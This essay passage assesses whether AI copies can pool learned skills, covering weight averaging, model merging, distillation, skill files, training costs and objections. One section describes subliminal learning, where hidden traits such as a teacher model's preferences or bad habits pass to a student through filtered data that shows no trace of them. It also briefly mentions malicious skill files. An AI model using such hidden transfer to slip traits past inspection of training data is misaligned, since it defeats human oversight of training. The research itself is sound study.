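Hinton's averaging loses nothing in the setting for which engineers designed it. In ordinary large-scale training, each of R copies works out from its own data how the weights should change, and every copy then applies the average. In the simplest method, the change is

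−η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R

where each g is one copy's estimate of the direction in which errors increase, and η sets the size of the step. This is exactly the change that a single model would have made after seeing all the data at once. But the copies have to exchange their results at every step, which takes very fast connections.

Copies in distant data centres have to take many training steps between exchanges, which usually makes the result worse. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, note that for a fixed total amount of training, performance falls steadily as engineers add copies. In their own tests with 8 to 96 copies, this drop shrank as the models and the data grew, and better methods of calculating each copy's changes reduced it further. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports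 worse results than ordinary training at most model sizes, although two copies did better for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. Better engineering may well remove most of the remaining drop in performance.

Patel's firm needs something harder, because its copies would spend weeks or months on different jobs. The closest experiments train several specialists from one model and then try to recombine them. Let θ be the original weights and Δ₁ to Δ₆ the changes that training made in six specialists. The average of all seven models is

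θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₆) / 7

so each specialist's learning enters at a seventh of its strength, unless other specialists changed the same weights in the same direction.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, tried this with six specialists at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. They measured how much of the specialists' average improvement each method kept:

| Method | Share of the improvement kept |
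|---|---|
| Plain average of the weights | 24% |
| Best method of merging weights | 42% |
| Best earlier method based on distillation | 80% |
| Liang and colleagues' method, which averages first and then distils | 97% |

On two of the six skills, the plain average of the specialists scored below the original model. The whole improvement was only 3.6 points, from 70.1 to 73.7, so a one-point difference in score equals 28 percentage points in the table.

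Averaging worked much better in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which merged five specialist models at the Chinese retailer JD.com with equal weight. The merged model closed 74 per cent of the gap between the original model and the best specialist in each subject. Still, one specialist scored slightly higher overall than the merged model. Two of the five had also trained on several subjects before specialising, so some of their skills probably overlapped. Liang and colleagues think that merging works well when specialists stay close to their common starting point and badly when they drift far from it, which would make copies hardest to merge when their skills differ most.

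*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that merged agents did about as well as an agent trained on all the tasks together. But all the agents, including the jointly trained one, completed only 12 to 16 per cent of the tasks, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Merging more models also helps less and less. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), the error after merging k experts in one subject falls towards a floor as

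floor + A / (k + b)

and most of the improvement comes from the first five or six. If b were zero, five experts would remove 80 per cent of the avoidable error that remains with one, and the next 995 would share the other 20 per cent.

Patel expects the central model to learn from written summaries, the copies' internal representations and direct edits to its weights, so his proposal does not depend on plain averaging. These methods may work better than averaging, but he offers no evidence for his claim that they would preserve every copy's tacit knowledge.

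### Learning from a teacher's outputs

Distillation is the machine version of the slow education that Hinton describes. One model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In the form that many AI companies now use, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer. At each point in the answer, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training changes the student's weights to reduce

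Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. The sum is zero when they agree completely. The student thus practises and gets a correction at every word, which is close to what Ryle thought training should be.

Distillation takes much longer than copying a file but far less time than teaching a person. Liang and colleagues trained the student model for 164 rounds of 256 new questions each, about 42,000 in all, followed by ten shorter corrective rounds. The Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to combine more than ten specialist models. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says this practically avoids the losses that often come with merging weights.

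In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested what a student model learns by inventing facts that no model could have seen before. Each fact was a random table that assigned a digit to every pair of digits. The skill was combining several look-ups in a branching calculation while keeping track of earlier results. The student had already learned 20 of the tables but could not do the branching calculations.

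After learning from a teacher that had the skill, students solved 79 per cent of calculations with new branching patterns, compared with less than 1 per cent for a control group. Students of another teacher, which had learned five extra tables, got only 13 per cent of single look-ups in those tables right, and almost none when they had to chain several together. The skill transferred much better than the contents of the tables, which is nearly the reverse of Ryle's chess lesson, where the pupil learned only the maxims.

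This is probably because the formula multiplies each term by the student's probability, so an answer with a very low student probability hardly counts, even if the teacher's probability for it is close to 1. When Tang and Yang multiplied by the teacher's probabilities instead, the student learned far more of the facts. The loss therefore came largely from the choice of formula, which engineers can change.

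How well distillation works also depends on whether the teacher and student descend from the same base model. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* that students with this shared origin came close to their teacher's level, and that practising only mathematics problems also improved their programming. Students of an unrelated teacher improved mainly at what they had practised, and a more accurate unrelated teacher could produce a weaker student than a less accurate related one. Problems that the teacher never solved were as useful for training as those it always solved, so the students seem to have learned its way of reasoning rather than its answers.

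Student models could also pick up their teacher's weaknesses. When one teacher was worse at science than its student, the student's science score fell below where it had started. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that students also forgot some of their other abilities. They forgot more when the teacher had learned by imitating examples than when it had learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

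An expert can be too advanced to teach a beginner well, and the same seems to be true of models. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which small models learned less from a teacher model that was too far ahead of them.

### Traits that nobody meant to teach

Distillation can pass on more than its designers intend. Nief and colleagues describe the original experiment, in which Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, an effect Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning.

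They found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights. Their explanation was that two models with the same starting point are so alike that pulling the student towards the teacher's numbers also pulls it towards the teacher's other traits. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found that a shared starting point helps a lot but isn't necessary. The table gives their results for students that learned from the teacher's numbers. It counts transfer as clear when the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did:

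| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Typical rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

In a second design, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities, as in on-policy distillation. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage.

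Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student model said "wolf" about 50 per cent of the time when it saw the same opening instruction as during training, but only 13 per cent of the time without it, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model. The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

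A preference for cats is harmless, and these experiments don't establish that more serious traits pass as easily. But they show that reading a student model's training data may not reveal everything the model will learn, which can include its teacher's bad habits.

### Written skills for machines

AI agents can also learn from documents. A skill file is a folder of instructions, sometimes with examples and small programs, that an agent opens while it works. Using one doesn't change the model's weights, and any company's model can read it.

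*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of models and supporting software. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours. Files written by human experts raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and short, focused files helped more than exhaustive ones. The weakest model gained only four percentage points, as Polanyi might have expected, but the next weakest gained 17.

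Some agents had to write their own files first, and then scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no files. Sometimes they never opened the files, and sometimes they had confidently written things that were wrong. But they wrote the files before trying the task, so the result is weak evidence about notes that an agent makes from experience.

Skill files also help less when nobody has picked out the right one. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that success rates fall as agents have to search larger and messier collections. Even so, finding and refining files raised one model's success on a general test of computer tasks from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a survey of 138,133 public skill files, argues that we should first ask whether other agents can find and use a file outside the setting where its author wrote it. It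 also cites a study that found 620 malicious files among about 150,000. These are especially dangerous to a reader who cannot judge the advice.

### What the first copy costs

The eighty seconds don't include the time it took to train the model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek later put the cost of the final training run for its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 at only $5.6 million, but that figure left out the preceding research and failed experiments. A comparison with human teaching should include these, just as it includes a surgeon's early mistakes.

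Companies also pay people for their expertise. Specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers write problems, demonstrate good answers and grade the models' attempts. Mercor, a firm that recruits them, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour. That comes to

$1,500,000 / $85 ≈ 17,600 hours a day

or the full-time work of about 2,200 people. Mercor is only one such firm, and its contractors serve several AI companies.

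Training an AI model still costs money, but it only has to be done once. If the first copy costs F and n copies are used, each copy's share is F/n. If the first copy cost $1 billion and a million copies were used, each share would be $1,000, less than the cost of five hours of the operating-theatre time that Bridges and Diamond counted for surgical residents. With ten copies, each share would be $100 million.

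Copying a trained model, like writing a skill down, favours skills that many people want. A general model still helps rare skills, because they share the cost of basic training with everything else the model can do. A company that wanted a model to clamp sapphire crystals would not have to teach it English, but would still have to record somebody like Checkhov at work.

### Learning on the job

Most AI models in use at the end of 2026 do not change their weights as they work. Downes (2026) notes in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that developers normally train a model and then freeze it. The model can still use the current conversation and the documents it opens. Some agents also keep notes for later, so an AI employee would build up notes over a year in a company while its weights stayed the same. Developers may also use records of its work to train the next version.

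This weakens Patel's account more than Hinton's. Hinton is mostly describing how models learn during training, when thousands of machines average their weight changes. Patel's account requires AI workers that keep learning on the job and then pool what they have learned. If their weights don't change, there is nothing to average. Engineers can copy an agent's notes exactly, but the notes contain only what the agent recorded, and even expert surgeons left out a great deal.

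This may change soon. Downes thinks people may come to see a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues as a turning point. In it, a model with 27 billion weights adjusts them itself. The researchers tested the model by damaging it and having it repair the fault, and larger models made better repairs. Repairing damage is still a long way from learning a new job from experience. If models learn to change their own weights at work, copies will also start to differ from one another, and their owners will have to merge them with the methods that lost so much at Kuaishou, or distil them.

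### Objections to instant transfer

One objection to a company of copies is that they all make the same mistakes. Suppose that several reviewers each estimate whether a plan will work, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of n such estimates is then as reliable as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two independent reviewers. Craft families had this problem too, but a human firm usually hires people with more varied training. An AI firm could give its copies different instructions, or pay for a second opinion from another company's model. It also has one real advantage, because once somebody finds a mistake and corrects it, every copy can have the correction the same day. Somebody has to find it first, and a reviewer with the same blind spot probably won't.

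Copies also start without knowledge of the site where they will work. Like von Hippel's engineers, they could not tell in advance which facts about the site would matter. Once one copy has learned the site, though, it can leave good notes, and unlike a human expert, it will not retire. Notes would help least with details that no one has recognised as important, such as the impurity in Fogbank.

Other lessons take time because the world is slow to give results. Suppose that learning a skill takes k rounds of trying something, seeing the results and changing the method. Each round needs m trials of length w, which R copies share between them, and the results arrive after a delay d. The total time is

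T = k (m w / R + d)

More copies shorten the first part of T but not the second, so T never falls below k × d. Fifty robot surgeons could each remove a prostate on the same morning, but their five-year recurrence rates would still take five years to measure. Five rounds of improvement would mean 25 years of waiting. Surgeons avoid some of this wait by watching for earlier signs, such as cancer at the edge of the removed tissue, and machines could do the same. Accurate enough simulations could also help. Patel accepts a version of this objection. He thinks a firm's internal plans would still need a slower outside check, which markets provide through profits and losses.

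A trained model can be copied perfectly, but its owner decides who gets a copy. Patel expects weights and data to become a company's main protection against competitors, since labour would be easy to copy. His example is that General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers but cannot get its self-driving model or driving data. Guild masters, by contrast, let their apprentices watch them work. A rival can try to distil a model from its published answers, but it usually can't see the full probabilities that the best methods use, and Li, Kong and colleagues found that learning from an unrelated teacher model works less well. Some companies do give their weights away. Many of these experiments used Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba has published for anyone to download.

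Collins would object that some knowledge belongs to a society, whose members keep it up to date by living among one another. Language models pose a problem for the strongest form of this view, because they have learned many social conventions from text without anyone spelling them out. But that text was written before a certain date. Customs and professional standards change afterward, and every copy of a model will be out of date in the same way until someone retrains it.

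Patel's idea of copying whole teams partly answers this objection. If some skill belongs to a partnership, as Jaravel and colleagues suggest, a company could copy both partners. But it could not copy people outside the company, so a copied manager in Arizona would still have to deal with officials and unions who had never met the original.
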